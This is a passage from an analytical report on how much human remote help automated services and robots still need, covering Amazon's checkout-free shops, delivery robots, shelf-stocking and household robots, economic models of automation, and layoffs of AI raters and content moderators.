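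Google gave these figures to The New York Times, which tried the service and found that people completed three out of four successful bookings. If that means exactly four bookings, the result doesn't contradict Google's figures. If people are involved in 40% of calls, they would be involved in at least three out of four calls about 18% of the time.

Google expected the human share to fall as the software improved. According to 9to5Google, Nick Fox, the executive in charge, said the company was not "aggressively" trying to remove people because doing so could make the calls worse for the businesses that received them. The operators were therefore protecting businesses that had never chosen to use the product. The 2019 figures describe a single moment, so they cannot show whether the human share fell.

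### What could have reduced the reviews

Presto's agents entered 100% of orders on its first version and about 70% on the pilot. The first version could not complete an order without them, so adding any component that worked some of the time would have lowered their share. A further fall during the pilot would suggest that the system was learning, but there is no sign of one. In February 2024, Presto was still reporting that at least 70% of orders needed human intervention.

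At Just Walk Out, the number of reviews per sale probably did fall after 2022. Amazon says it did, and the 700 figure may date from when the system needed people most. Between September 2020 and September 2022, the company opened 63 Fresh shops, most of them with the system. Jenkins told Forrester that a completely new kind of shop sometimes needs manual work at the start, and that this work shrinks as the models learn.

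Part of the fall could also have come from moving to shops where people buy less. Suppose the software is unsure about 3% of items, and that its doubts about different items are independent. A visit goes to a reviewer if at least one item is in doubt. For a visit with *n* items, the chance of that is

1 − 0.97ⁿ

For a weekly shop of 40 items this is about 70%. For three items at a stadium kiosk, it is about 9%. The same software, with the same error rate, would need nearly eight times as many reviews per sale in the supermarket. (The 3% is invented, chosen to give 70% for the weekly shop.)

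The number of items per visit may also explain why Amazon struggled to reach its target in the large shops. To limit reviews to 5% of 40-item visits, the software could be unsure about only 0.13% of items, which is 23 times lower than 3%. For three-item visits, the limit would be 1.7%.

Jenkins gave Forrester a second reason why small shops are easier, which is that shops with nearly identical shelf plans needed little or no human intervention. A model that has learned one stadium kiosk has largely learned the next, but a supermarket with its own layout brings thousands of new combinations of product and shelf. This supports the builders' view as long as the shops stay alike. It also means Amazon's choice of customers could explain much of any fall in remote review.

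Some shops avoid the recognition problem by using a version of Amazon's system in which every item carries a radio tag and a gate reads the tags as the customer leaves. VentureBeat reports that this version needs no ceiling cameras or shelf sensors. Nobody has to replay a video to check whether the shopper took the blue shirt or the black one. Shops that use it would lower the number of reviews, but reviewers' earlier corrections would not have caused the drop.

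Better models presumably also helped. Replacing the chain with a single model removed one source of error, and the newest version has a slower mode that handles cases that would once have gone to a person. Amazon reports that both changes improved accuracy but does not say by how much. The models learned from retail data that people had helped to label, so their improvement depended partly on the reviewers' work.

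Amazon could measure the reviewers' contribution by training one version of the model with their corrections and another without them, then testing both on the same recorded visits. AgiBot's engineers made a similar comparison for their robots. Without such a test, Kumar's account supports at most the claim that the reviewers' labels were necessary in the early large shops and that Amazon used them for that purpose. It does not show that the labels later reduced the number of reviews.

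Some review is likely to remain however good the software becomes, because, as Kumar points out, a system can't audit itself. The amount needn't grow in proportion to sales. If 1% of receipts were wrong and Amazon wanted to measure that rate to within 0.2 percentage points, the usual sampling formula would require reviewers to check about 9,500 randomly chosen receipts, whether the system had issued a million or a hundred million. That would be about 1% of the first total and 0.01% of the second. But if Amazon wanted the same precision for each of 360 shops separately, reviewers would have to check about 3.4 million receipts.

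## Delivery, shelf-stocking and household robots: whether remote control declined

A robot that stops halfway across a road needs help at once, whereas a reviewer can correct a shop receipt after the customer has left. Companies that run robots in streets, stockrooms and homes therefore keep operators on duty while the machines work. Most of these companies say their robots need less help than they used to, but hardly any publish a consistent measure of this from year to year. The evidence consists of interviews with executives, company announcements, a few staffing figures and one field study, and much of it comes from people with a commercial interest.

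### From pilots to supervisors

Early delivery robots needed constant human direction. Kiwibot, which started delivering food around the University of California, Berkeley, in 2017, hired operators in Colombia to direct its robots. The San Francisco Chronicle reported in 2019 that an operator sent each robot a new instruction every five to ten seconds and could handle up to three robots at a time. An operator with three robots had to send an instruction every two or three seconds.

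Coco Robotics, a Los Angeles company founded in 2020, began with people driving its robots remotely. AutoFutures interviewed its chief executive, Zach Rash, in about 2022 and described the service as "partially autonomous", with 97% of deliveries on time. Rash saw "no need to wait for full self-driving before delivering a useful product". The 97% figure covers pilots and software together, so it doesn't show how much of the driving people did.

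Like other builders, Rash was betting that a working business could supply the data to train its robots' models. Coco Robotics' *Autonomy at Coco* describes the company's plan as building a business that brings in money and data, then training models on the data. The company says its robots produce tens of thousands of hours of data a month as a by-product of ordinary deliveries.

Coco still relied on remote pilots in 2025. When the delivery app DoorDash began sending orders to Coco's robots, R&D World described people who watched the camera feeds and took control at busy junctions, construction zones and awkward drop-offs. That implies software handled some of the easier stretches. In July the company still called its machines "human-piloted sidewalk robots" on its web page *We're Building the City of the Future*.

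Rash told Asplund that year, in *Zach Rash & Daniel Singer, CEO & CBO of Coco Robotics*, that remote operators made up most of the variable cost of a trip. Software switched them between orders, and even between countries, so an idle operator could take over other robots. Rash wanted each operator to look after ten robots once the software needed help rarely enough, but said that Coco would always keep some operators.

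Ten robots per operator is a demanding target because hot food has to arrive within 15 or 20 minutes. Suppose a rescue takes five minutes and an operator has ten robots driving. The operator will be free 90% of the time only if each robot needs help no more than once in about eight hours of driving, or 33 trips of 15 minutes. Even then, the operator would be busy with another robot for one call in ten, so about 0.3% of trips would involve a late rescue. Rash wanted reliability to approach 99.9%, or failures on about 0.1% of trips. Letting any free operator take the call, as Coco does, makes the target easier to reach.

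In October 2025 Coco announced the Physical AI Lab, a research lab led by Bolei Zhou, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. *Scaling Physical AI for Sidewalk Autonomy* (Zhou, 2025) describes three sources of training. Two are video from the whole fleet and practice in simulated streets, some of them rebuilt from that video. The third is the operators, who monitor the robots during deliveries and step in when a situation is ambiguous. Coco is developing methods that learn directly from each intervention.

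Even the size of the fleet is uncertain. Coco's announcement, published by MarTech Series as *Renowned AI Researcher Bolei Zhou Joins Coco Robotics*, refers to data from thousands of robots. *Autonomy at Coco*, which also welcomes Zhou, refers to hundreds of robots, and Rash told Asplund there were around 1,000. The largest figure may include retired robots. Estimates of interventions per robot would differ widely depending on which figure is used.

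The strongest claim of a decline came in February 2026, when Coco Robotics (2026) launched a new robot, Coco 2, as "the shift from human-guided robotics to full autonomy". In *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026), the company says the robot runs without remote human drivers, but its announcement gave no intervention rate. Jones also reports that human workers and the robots' sensors track congested areas so the robots can avoid them. Some workers have apparently moved from driving robots to advising on routes.

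Seven months separate "human-piloted" from "full autonomy", but the change may have been more gradual, because the web page may have been out of date and the robots of 2025 already did some of their own driving. If Coco kept its older robots working after the launch, its operators' total hours would have depended on how quickly it replaced those robots. Coco 2 also travels on roads and in bike lanes where the law allows, at up to 13 miles an hour, and will meet problems there that did not arise on the pavement.

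Since 2022, Coco's operators have probably shifted from steering the robots to watching them and stepping in. Every dated statement supporting this comes from the company or from reporters it spoke to. Coco could test it by publishing the operator-hours it paid for per delivery in 2022 and in 2026.

### What Serve and Starship publish

Serve Robotics, which Uber spun off in 2021, is easier to study because it is publicly traded. In its second-quarter results, the company reported that it had deployed more than 2,000 robots, which deliver for more than 4,000 restaurants (Serve Robotics, 2026). According to BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot*, the company emphasises autonomy but keeps trained supervisors available to step in. BTW Media calls the rate of remote assistance "the hidden labor line" and finds that Serve's figures are not enough to work out whether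 an average delivery makes money.

Serve Robotics lists safety incidents arising from human supervision among the risks in its securities filings. Remote workers who rescue a robot can also make it crash, so fewer interventions would prevent some accidents as well as reduce total wages.

Serve's accounts give only a loose upper limit on how much remote help its robots get. *The Salary Hiding Inside the Robot*, a 2026 essay on Serve and Starship, puts one recent quarter's delivery costs at $12 million, against $3 million of revenue. That is about $2,000 per robot per month for 2,000 robots. If operators cost $20 an hour (a figure assumed for illustration), it would pay for 100 hours of remote work per robot each month, or more than three hours a day. The true figure must be lower, because the same money pays for repairs, charging and staff on the street, but the accounts don't show whether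 it is closer to five hours a month or fifty.

Starship, which two founders of Skype started in 2014, has many of its robots on university campuses. According to the essay, nobody in the industry publishes interventions per mile, and going from 99% to 99.9% autonomous cuts the wage bill to a tenth. That reduction applies only to the time operators spend helping robots, not to the time they spend watching or waiting.

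The essay's better point is that a company has to staff for its worst hour, because a rainstorm that confuses one robot's cameras confuses every robot in the city. The standard queueing formula assumes that robots get into trouble independently, so it gives too few operators. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 robots need help at an average moment, which keeps 20 operators busy. If a storm hits a city with 300 of the robots and raises the share needing help there to 10%, the company needs 30 operators for that city and 14 for the others, more than twice the usual number. Coco's practice of moving operators between countries should help, since it is unlikely to be raining everywhere at once.

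Percentages from a campus and a city centre also can't be compared. Rash told Asplund that other companies had first worked out where their software could operate and then gone there, and that it isn't very hard to make a vehicle carry food 100 feet from a dining hall. Rash competes with these companies, but the point is sound. A company that starts on easy ground and expands into cities may report more interventions per mile even as its software improves.

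### Staff in plain clothes

Companies say even less about employees who stand near the robot. The best evidence about them comes from Seoul. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) did more than 120 hours of fieldwork over two weeks in two districts where delivery robots had been running with government support for at least 18 months. One is a central business district with the city's largest outdoor fleet, and the other is a mix of homes and shops with more than 20 robots.

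They walked alongside the robots on their rounds. They also interviewed the robots' field operators and the owners and staff of 15 businesses, and had more than 30 short conversations with people who regularly shared the pavement with the robots, such as couriers and cleaners.

Employees in casual clothes and face masks followed the robots, blending into the crowd so that the robots appeared to travel alone. They used smartphones and controllers to change a robot's route or speed and to deal with faults. At the end of a delivery, they hid in a nearby building and came out only if the customer had trouble collecting the order. In the mornings, they manually drove the robots to their waiting places, where the docking stations had large signs reading "autonomous driving". Cheon and Shin call this staged autonomy, a performance of self-sufficiency that depends on people staying out of sight.

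The employees who followed the robots were only a few steps away, so they were not remote operators. A company that counted only remote interventions could truthfully report none on a route where an employee with a controller walked behind the robot all the way.

The study does not show how often the followers used their controllers, and some trips may not have had a follower. A building's facility manager told the researchers that when a young man was following a robot, it must be a "test day", which suggests that nobody followed on other days. Both districts are official showcases, where the city, the robot companies and the shops all gain when the robots perform smoothly. A company that has to make money from deliveries has less reason to send a person behind every robot, since that person could make the delivery instead.

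Shop staff had taken on other work. Motorcycle couriers come in to collect orders, but a café owner told Cheon and Shin that someone has to carry orders outside and load them into the robots. Staff also split large orders between several robots, watched a separate app, and got automated calls if they opened the lid late. A parked bicycle could stop a robot until a passer-by moved it. A count of operators' interventions would not include any of this help.

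At lunchtime some shops stopped accepting robot orders, so people made the most crowded trips. That would improve any average the robot company published.

### Fifty robots per person in Japan

Shelf-stocking robots work in a much simpler setting than a Seoul pavement. The people in Manila who look after Telexistence's robots work for its partner Astro Robotics. The most quoted figure for how much help the robots need, 4%, comes from Rest of World's 2025 reporting.

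Slashdot's wording suggests a share of time, while Robohorizon's *Japan's Store Robots Get Human Pilots From Afar* (2025) reports that the software fails in about 4% of cases. The staffing figures help somewhat in choosing between these readings. The office's 60 or so people, each working 40 hours a week, can keep about 14 on duty around the clock. With one robot in each of 300 shops, each person on duty would have about 21 robots, well below the maximum of 50.

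If the 4% refers to time and the robots work day and night, an operator with 21 robots would be helping one of them 84% of the time, and many calls would have to wait. The workload would be manageable if the robots stood idle for half the day. If the 4% refers to drinks, and every shop restocks 1,000 a day, the office would handle 12,000 rescues a day, which at 30 seconds each would take about 30% of the staff's time. Both estimates assume that all 60 people are operators, which may not be true.

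NVIDIA's earlier account of the robots put their success rate at more than 98%, so fewer than 2% of drinks needed a person. Comparing that with the later figure of 4% doesn't show whether the need for help rose or fell. The difference could mean that it doubled, but it could equally mean that operators now step in before a drink falls, that newer shops have more awkward shelves, or that the two figures count different things.

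Most of the human work still disappeared when the robots arrived, and a small part moved abroad. A shop worker used to put 1,000 bottles and cans on the shelves in a day. If the 4% refers to drinks, a person in Manila now handles about 40 of them. Telexistence says that this frees shop staff from heavy work in a cold room. The published figures don't show whether the part done abroad has shrunk since.

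The system logs every intervention to improve the AI, according to Robohorizon, but the data may be most useful for a different robot. Telexistence has an agreement with Seven-Eleven Japan to develop humanoid shop robots, and describes its drinks robot, Ghost, as a data collection platform already running at scale. It plans to combine that platform with Seven-Eleven's more than 20,000 stores to train vision-language-action models for the humanoids.

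The recordings from Manila could help a humanoid perform better at first without reducing the help that Ghost needs. A humanoid that does several jobs in a shop will also face more kinds of problems than an arm that only moves drinks. Remote work could therefore grow even as the models improve.

The known changes since 2025 are in the number of shops. In 2025 Telexistence was still planning to put its robots into 7-Eleven shops, according to Human Progress. Telexistence has since announced an expansion of its drinks service, using a 7-Eleven bakery counter to illustrate the benefits. FamilyMart intends to put drink-stocking robots in all of its shops from next year. The 4% figure for operators' help appears to be the latest one made public.

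### A household robot with an expert on call

In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid robot for the home, at $20,000 or $499 a month by subscription. In *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised that it would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights from the first day. For chores NEO doesn't know, the owner can book a 1X "Expert", who guides the robot through the job while the system records it for training.

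The launch left unclear how much NEO could do without the expert. Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal spent a day with the robot as it put forks in a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded a sweater and fetched water from a fridge. An operator in a headset controlled it for all of these tasks, according to the Russian magazine Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said that operators will do much of the work at first, that early buyers must accept that an employee can see their homes through the robot's cameras, and that the company cannot improve the product without their data.

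A month later, Crowe (2025) praised the hardware in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid* but described a major gap between what NEO could do and the autonomous robot 1X was promising for 2026. Crowe had yet to see any humanoid complete a household chore from start to finish.

1X has since said that the gap is closing. In a press release on its "world model", which predicts how a scene will change, the company said NEO was starting to learn on its own and could now act in "countless scenarios". A success rate on a dozen named chores would be more useful to a buyer. In July 2026 1X showed NEO's new hands screwing in a light bulb, assembling Lego and picking grapes. Engineers had programmed some of those movements in advance or controlled them remotely, according to a WIRED interview cited in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026).

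It is unclear whether any customers had the robot by late 2026. In May, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*, the company had started full production in Hayward, California, and planned its first deliveries to private customers by the end of the year. Contrary Research's *1X* reported in August that "initial consumer deployments" had begun. But on November 3, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming" and wrote that Børnich had promised home deliveries within the year. The August and November accounts could both be right if the August deployments were trials in a few selected homes.

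Koetsier describes 1X employees successfully using NEO heads rejected by the factory to control appliances in their homes. In a video, someone asks a head on a bookshelf to pick a film, and the television starts playing one. This is useful and may well have needed no operator, but a head alone can't do physical chores such as folding laundry. Notebookcheck reported in May that 1X expects its experts to take on the chores NEO can't manage, but the company had not said which ones those were.

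An expert session also differs from a rescue in Manila because one person controls one robot for the whole chore, an operator ratio of one. If an operator cost 1X $5 an hour, the $499 monthly subscription would cover about 100 hours of remote work, or more than three hours a day. At $25 an hour, it would cover about 20 hours a month. (Both wages are invented, and the calculation ignores the cost of the robot.) With cheap enough operators, the company could sell a cleaning service for years without the robot learning to clean by itself, so healthy sales would not show that NEO had become autonomous.

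Other makers are behind schedule or still testing. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Tesla now aims to deliver its Optimus humanoid to customers in late 2027, and that the company cites the robot's hands, durability and AI as obstacles. Figure, a Californian company, has published a better measure than most. Its humanoids completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never been in, according to Salvador (2026) in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task.

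If Figure's 56% success rate held for every chore, a household that asked for three a day would see at least one go wrong on about four days in five. The more important result for the future of remote work is that a version of the model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour succeeded in only 9% of trials. So recordings of people can prepare a robot for homes where no operator has ever worked. Børnich may still be right that data from customers' homes is worth more, since Figure did not test that, but the model reached 56% without it.

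### Operators who work before there is a customer

Some of the remote work happens before the product goes on sale. Tutor Intelligence, a company near Boston, has 100 robot arms in a building used only to collect data. The Miami Herald reports that ten people in Boston and others in Mexico and the Philippines control the arms remotely. The recordings help train Sonny, a factory robot due for release later in 2026. Josh Gruenstein, a co-founder, says the building is a way to give Sonny enough initial intelligence to go into the field.

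If Sonny needed help on 5% of tasks in its first month at a factory, and a rival that trained on the job needed help on 40%, Tutor's customers would see far fewer interventions. But Tutor might have paid for just as many hours of teleoperation per robot as the rival. Comparing the two requires adding the hours worked before and after launch and dividing the total by the number of robots in service. China's more than 40 state-owned centres for robot data do similar preparatory work, according to the Miami Herald, though the people there are in the same building as the robots.

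### Where remote control fell and where it moved

| Product | Earlier evidence | Latest evidence | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coco's delivery robots | Remote pilots, about 2022 | "Full autonomy" for a new model, February 2026, with no rate | Coco Robotics, AutoFutures |
| Serve's delivery robots | None found on a comparable measure | More than 2,000 robots deployed, 2026, with supervisors available | Serve Robotics, BTW Media |
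| Delivery robots in Seoul | None | Staff followed the robots on foot, 2026 study | Cheon and Shin |
| Telexistence's shelf robots | Help with under 2% of drinks | Help in about 4% of cases, 2025 | NVIDIA, Robohorizon |
| 1X's household robot | Operator did every task in a press test, 2025 | Experts still on offer, 2026, with no list of unaided chores | Компьютерра, Notebookcheck |

No product in the table has two figures on the same measure at different dates, so none can be shown to need less remote control than it did. Coco comes closest to showing a decline, because steering a robot for a whole trip takes more work, by any measure, than stepping in at a difficult junction. Telexistence's robots did reduce human work, but the evidence only compares shops with and without a robot.

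In Seoul, people near the robots did work that a customer would have assumed the software did. Coco still has workers tracking congestion, and Tutor's operators did their work before customers saw the robot. These cases fit the sceptics' expectation that work moves elsewhere, but they do not show that the amount of work stayed the same, because nobody measured the hours before and after.

The three kinds of product differ in how long a stuck robot can wait for help. In a shop, a fallen drink can stay on its side for several minutes without a shopper noticing. Hot food can't wait that long, so a delivery company needs spare operators even when its robots rarely fail. A household chore can usually wait until the evening, so 1X has owners book a time, which lets it keep its operators busy. A household robot could therefore be the cheapest of the three to staff per hour of help, even though it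 needs by far the most help.

The three kinds of robot also differ in how much one robot's experience helps the next. Convenience-store stockrooms resemble each other, and the robot does one job in them. Pavements vary more. Homes vary most, and the robots there have many different chores to do. The need for operators should therefore fall first in stockrooms and last in homes. Homes do seem to be last, but there is no sign of a decline in stockrooms since 2025.

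One possible reason is that removing the last 4% would save Telexistence only the wages of one office in Manila, while having the same engineers work on more shops, or on a humanoid that does other jobs, could bring in far more. If the sceptics' economic argument is right, the company should start trying to remove the remaining remote help once it has robots in many thousands of shops.

The first useful numbers on household robots could come soon. Owners of NEO book each expert session through an app, so 1X will know from its first month of deliveries how many hours of teleoperation an average home uses. If it published that figure every quarter for the same group of early buyers, it would be the first of these companies to let outsiders see whether its robots were learning to do the work.

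## What happens to the operators' jobs and pay

When a company installs a remotely supported machine, the first jobs it cuts are those of on-site workers such as cashiers, couriers and shelf stackers. It also creates jobs for remote operators, usually in another city or country. How long those jobs last depends on how fast the machines improve and how many the company installs.

The shelf-stocking robots allow a rough estimate of how much remote work replaces the shop work they take over. Suppose a shop worker takes ten seconds to put a drink on the shelf (an invented figure). Stocking 1,000 drinks a day in a busy store then takes about 2.8 hours, and 300 such stores need about 830 hours a day. If all of the roughly 60 people in the Manila office work as operators for 40 hours a week, their employer pays for about 340 hours a day, including time spent watching and waiting. That would be about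 two hours of remote work for every five hours of shop work, in a country where labor costs less. If each operator looked after 50 robots, the highest figure reported, it would be only about one hour for every six.

The loss of 830 hours does not necessarily lead to dismissals. Each shop loses less than three hours from its daily rota, and its staff may spend that time on other work, as most of the cashiers Moradi and colleagues interviewed did when self-checkout arrived. Couriers are more at risk because their whole job is delivery. If one operator looks after ten robots, as Coco's chief executive hopes, and the robots are as quick as couriers, an hour of remote work replaces about ten hours of courier work.

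### Why better machines can mean more operators

In the earlier example, the fleet triples while the help each machine needs halves, so the operators' work grows by half (3 × ½ = 1.5). If staffing grew in proportion, a company with ten operators would need 15, but 14 might be enough because a larger crew copes better with uneven demand. In the invented service used earlier to compare measures of autonomy, 100 machines kept five people busy on average, and with ten operators about 4% of requests had to wait. If the service had 300 machines that each needed half as much help, 14 operators would keep that share below 4%, according to the same queueing formula.

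Halving the number of interventions doesn't always halve the work. Engineers tend to automate the easy cases first, so the remaining ones may take longer. If interventions halved but each took 50% longer, the work per machine would fall by only a quarter. Tripling the fleet would then multiply the operators' total work by 2.25.

Growth can hide the effect of improvement for years. Suppose each robot needs 30% less help every year. The company starts with 300 robots and 60 operators, and doubles its fleet every year until it has 4,800 robots and no more shops to put them in. Ignoring the savings from larger crews, its staffing would look like this:

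| Year | Robots | Help per robot, compared with the start | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 100% | 60 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 49% | 118 |
| 4 | 4,800 | 24% | 230 |
| 6 | 4,800 | 12% | 113 |
| 8 | 4,800 | 6% | 55 |

The robots improve at a constant pace. Jobs begin to disappear in year five only because the company has stopped expanding, so an operator who joined in year three would have seen nothing but hiring before that.

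FamilyMart plans to put robots in its roughly 16,000 shops. If they needed as much help as today's robots, the Manila office would have to grow from 60 people to about 3,200. The office could stay at 60 only if the help each robot needs fell by about 98%. Even if the number of jobs grows or holds steady, the operators who made the first recordings may not keep theirs, because a growing company can hire new operators in a cheaper city.

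### Labour that trains its own replacement

Two economic models from 2026, both of a whole economy, give opposite results on whether the help per machine ever reaches zero.

In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) describe an economy with many tasks, each done by a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Each completed unit of a task adds a unit of data about it. With *D* units of data, a machine's productivity at the task is proportional to *D* raised to the power *η*, where *η* is between 0 and 1. At *η* = 0.2, doubling the data makes machines about 15% more productive. People can work without such data, so they keep the tasks with little data. By doing those tasks, they produce the data that later lets machines take over.

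Whether machines end up doing everything depends on a second number, *σ*, which measures how readily buyers switch from one task's output to another's when prices change. Full automation follows in the long run if

*σ* ≤ 1/*η*

At *η* = 0.2 the threshold is 5, so the condition holds unless tasks are very easy to substitute for one another. When machines make some tasks cheap, the economy still needs the others, just as a shop still needs drinks on its shelves however cheap its tills become. It therefore does more of those other tasks and collects data on them too. Above the threshold, buyers move towards whatever machines already do well, and data accumulates there instead. If tasks also differ enough in how much machines gain from data, people keep some of them permanently.

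That escape depends on each task's data being useful only for that task. If every task is connected to every other through a chain in which data from one task helps with the next, full automation follows whatever the values of *σ* and *η*. Telexistence is trying to create such a link by using recordings from a drinks robot to train a humanoid.

Under full automation, wages rise at first and then level off. Better machines raise the value of the work people still do, but people also crowd into fewer tasks, and in the long run the two effects cancel. If automation stays partial, wages grow without limit. Workers therefore do worse in the long run when their tasks are hard to replace with other tasks, because strong demand for those tasks generates the data used to automate them.

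Full automation can take a very long time. Once the process is well advanced, the share of tasks that people do shrinks in proportion to

*t* to the power −*η*/(1 − *η*)

where *t* is the time elapsed. At *η* = 0.2 the exponent is −¼, so halving the share takes 16 times as long as it took to get there. If people were down to 10% of tasks after ten years, they would reach 5% after 160. At *η* = 0.5 they would reach it after 20. Machines could do the tasks that remain, but people do them more cheaply, much as in the sceptics' example of a jam too rare to be worth automating.

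The slow decline depends on a fixed stock of machines. When Farboodi and colleagues let people save and invest in more machines, full automation arrives within a finite time, and wages still stagnate. The model also assumes that everyone who loses a task finds work on another, so it can't show what would happen to an operator whose office closed.

### Knowledge that needs constant repair

Ansari and colleagues start from a stock of AI capability that people build up by evaluating, auditing and handling exceptions. A fraction *δ* of the stock becomes useless each year, so people have to keep replacing it. When the economy settles down, the share of all labour that goes into this work is

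*s*\* = *γδ* / (*γδ* + (1 − *α*)(*r* + *δ*))

Here *γ* is the percentage by which productivity rises when capability rises by 1%, *α* is capital's share in production, and *r* is the discount rate, which sets how much less a future gain is worth than a present one. If *γ* = 0.05, *δ* = 0.2, *α* = 1/3 and *r* = 0.05, the numerator is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The second term of the denominator is 2/3 × 0.25, or about 0.167, which brings the denominator to about 0.177. The share is 0.01 ÷ 0.177, or about 5.7%, roughly one worker in eighteen.

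The paper's summary gives the long-run share as 5% to 7%. Ansari and colleagues estimated it by drawing each of the four numbers at random from a plausible range, 200,000 times. The average was 5.85%, but the middle 80% of results ran from 3.1% to 8.5%. They chose the ranges for *γ* and *δ* by judgment and call them conservative. The share depends heavily on *γ*. With the other numbers as above, it is 2.3% when *γ* = 0.02 and 8.8% when *γ* = 0.08.

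The result that some human work always remains also holds when the share of workers doing it is tiny. That share is positive whenever *δ*, the fraction of the stock that goes out of date each year, is positive. If *δ* were only a thousandth, about one worker in 700 would do this work.

Three of the four people who wrote the paper work for micro1, which supplies human data to AI developers, so they have a stake in the answer. Ansari and colleagues list Ali Ansari as the company's founder and chief executive, Mark Esposito as its chief economist, and Ava Fitoussy as a member of its technical staff. The fourth, Liu Zhang, is at Harvard. A month before the paper came out, Ansari (2026) argued in *Human data will be a $1 trillion/year market* that spending on such data could one day exceed that figure. This stake doesn't affect the paper's algebra, but it is a reason to be careful with numbers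 that the paper assumed and did not measure.

### Does what a machine learned go out of date?

| | Farboodi and colleagues | Ansari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What makes machines better | Data from every completed task, whoever does it | Human data work only |
| Does it go out of date? | No | Yes, a fraction *δ* each year |
| Human work in the long run | None, if *σ* ≤ 1/*η* or if all tasks are linked | Always some |

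The models differ on the second row. Farboodi and colleagues assume that a machine that has become better at a task stays better, because the task never changes. Ansari and colleagues assume that tools, surroundings and standards all change. For a shelf robot, a new gripper, a redesigned bottle or a head-office decision to display drinks differently could make old recordings less useful. In Ansari and colleagues' formula, if *δ* is zero, the share of human work is also zero.

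A company could measure this decay by leaving the software unchanged in a few of its robots for a year. If the robots needed no more help at the end than at the start, their training would still be good. If they needed help more often as their shops changed, the company could use the increase to estimate how much repair work to expect.

Even if knowledge decays, it matters who can renew it. In the first model, a machine's own work produces data, so a robot could learn to handle the new bottle from its own attempts. In the second, people have to supply the new knowledge. The phone-packaging robots fall in between, because they learned from one another but still needed people to mark their attempts.

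Even if there is always work for people, the present operators may not keep theirs. Ansari and colleagues expect each further improvement in a task to need less labour as the task matures, and workers to shift towards newer tasks. In their model, the drinks office in Manila could close while another office opened to train humanoids.

### Reviewers who may have trained their successors

Vertesi and colleagues described pre-automation as a plan to replace workers, based partly on what the workers' own activity reveals. The best-known cases in which such a plan may have been carried out are from 2025 and involve people who judged software's output. Their work was closer to remote review than to steering a robot.

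GlobalLogic, a contractor, employed people to rate and improve the answers of Google's AI products. More than 200 of them lost their jobs without warning, according to *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025), which draws on reporting by WIRED. Those laid off included "super raters", a group Google had begun to build in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* says that super raters needed a master's degree or a doctorate.

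Some raters believed they had been training their replacement. Internal documents seen by WIRED give this some support, since they concern a system that would rate answers automatically. But according to Tom's Hardware, nobody outside knows whether the system was ready to take over. Many raters had another explanation, that GlobalLogic was punishing them for complaining about pay. They had tried to form a union earlier in the year, and two of them filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such disputes. Google said GlobalLogic was responsible.

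HR Grapevine (2025) reports that GlobalLogic attributed the layoffs to a "ramp-down on the project" when it explained them to one worker. Employees also allege that the company kept hiring while it cut staff, which would be odd if software had taken over the work. The layoffs and the attempt to automate rating are both well documented, but no evidence made public at the time connects them. The reports date from soon after the layoffs and don't cover what work the raters found next.

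TikTok's case is stronger because the company itself planned to hand work to software. It employed about 400 people in Berlin, some of whom decided which videos broke its rules. These decisions determine what users see and can also serve as training labels. In 2025 TikTok announced that it would close the moderation team and pass the work to AI and contract workers, according to The Guardian's *TikTok to replace trust and safety team in Germany with AI* (2025). Eurofound (2025), the EU agency that tracks restructuring, counts 150 affected jobs in moderation and 15 in the live video department.

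heise online's *Berlin* reports that the moderators had trained the AI that was taking their jobs. The strikers said the same in their slogan, "We trained your machines, pay us what we deserve!", which European Federation of Journalists' *Germany* records. However, their union, ver.di, described the models as Chinese-sourced, according to Desmarais (2025). Moderators elsewhere presumably produced labels too, and TikTok has not published how much of the software's ability came from the Berlin team.

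It is also unclear how much of the work went to software. In its strike statement, which appears in The Left Berlin's *TikTok refuses to take responsibility* (2025), ver.di says that working conditions at the outside providers are significantly worse. To the extent that the videos went to those providers, the moderators lost their jobs to cheaper workers, as Casilli would expect. The moderators lose their jobs either way, but only work that passed to software is evidence that they trained their replacement.

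The Berlin staff went on strike in July and again in September. They wanted three years' salary as severance and 12 months' notice, according to WageIndicator's *Germany* (2025). The outcome is less well documented. Particle.news' *TikTok Berlin Moderation Layoffs Finalized as Social Plan Is Set*, an automated summary of other coverage, reports that TikTok sent out the dismissal notices and that an arbitration committee set severance at €17,000 or more, rising with length of service, with extra for children or a disability. The union ended the dispute without a collective agreement. At an assumed salary of €40,000 a year, €17,000 is about five months' pay, and the union had asked for 36 months.

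TikTok made similar cuts elsewhere in 2026. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that TikTok and Meta laid off hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain while betting on AI and moving part of the work elsewhere. In Dublin, TikTok planned 320 new posts, but about 300 workers would still leave overall (The Irish Times, *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin*, 2026). In November, some dismissed moderators were still fighting the company (Elton, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, 2026).

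### The example of call centres

Call centres employ far more people than robot companies do, and they have already recorded skilled workers to build software. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 5,000 support workers who received an AI assistant. Its developers had trained it on the conversations of the most successful staff, and it passed some of their know-how to everyone else. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained the most.

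How higher productivity affects jobs depends partly on how much work there is. If each worker resolves 15% more problems an hour, the employer needs about 13% fewer workers when the number of problems stays the same, but as many as before when customers bring 15% more problems.

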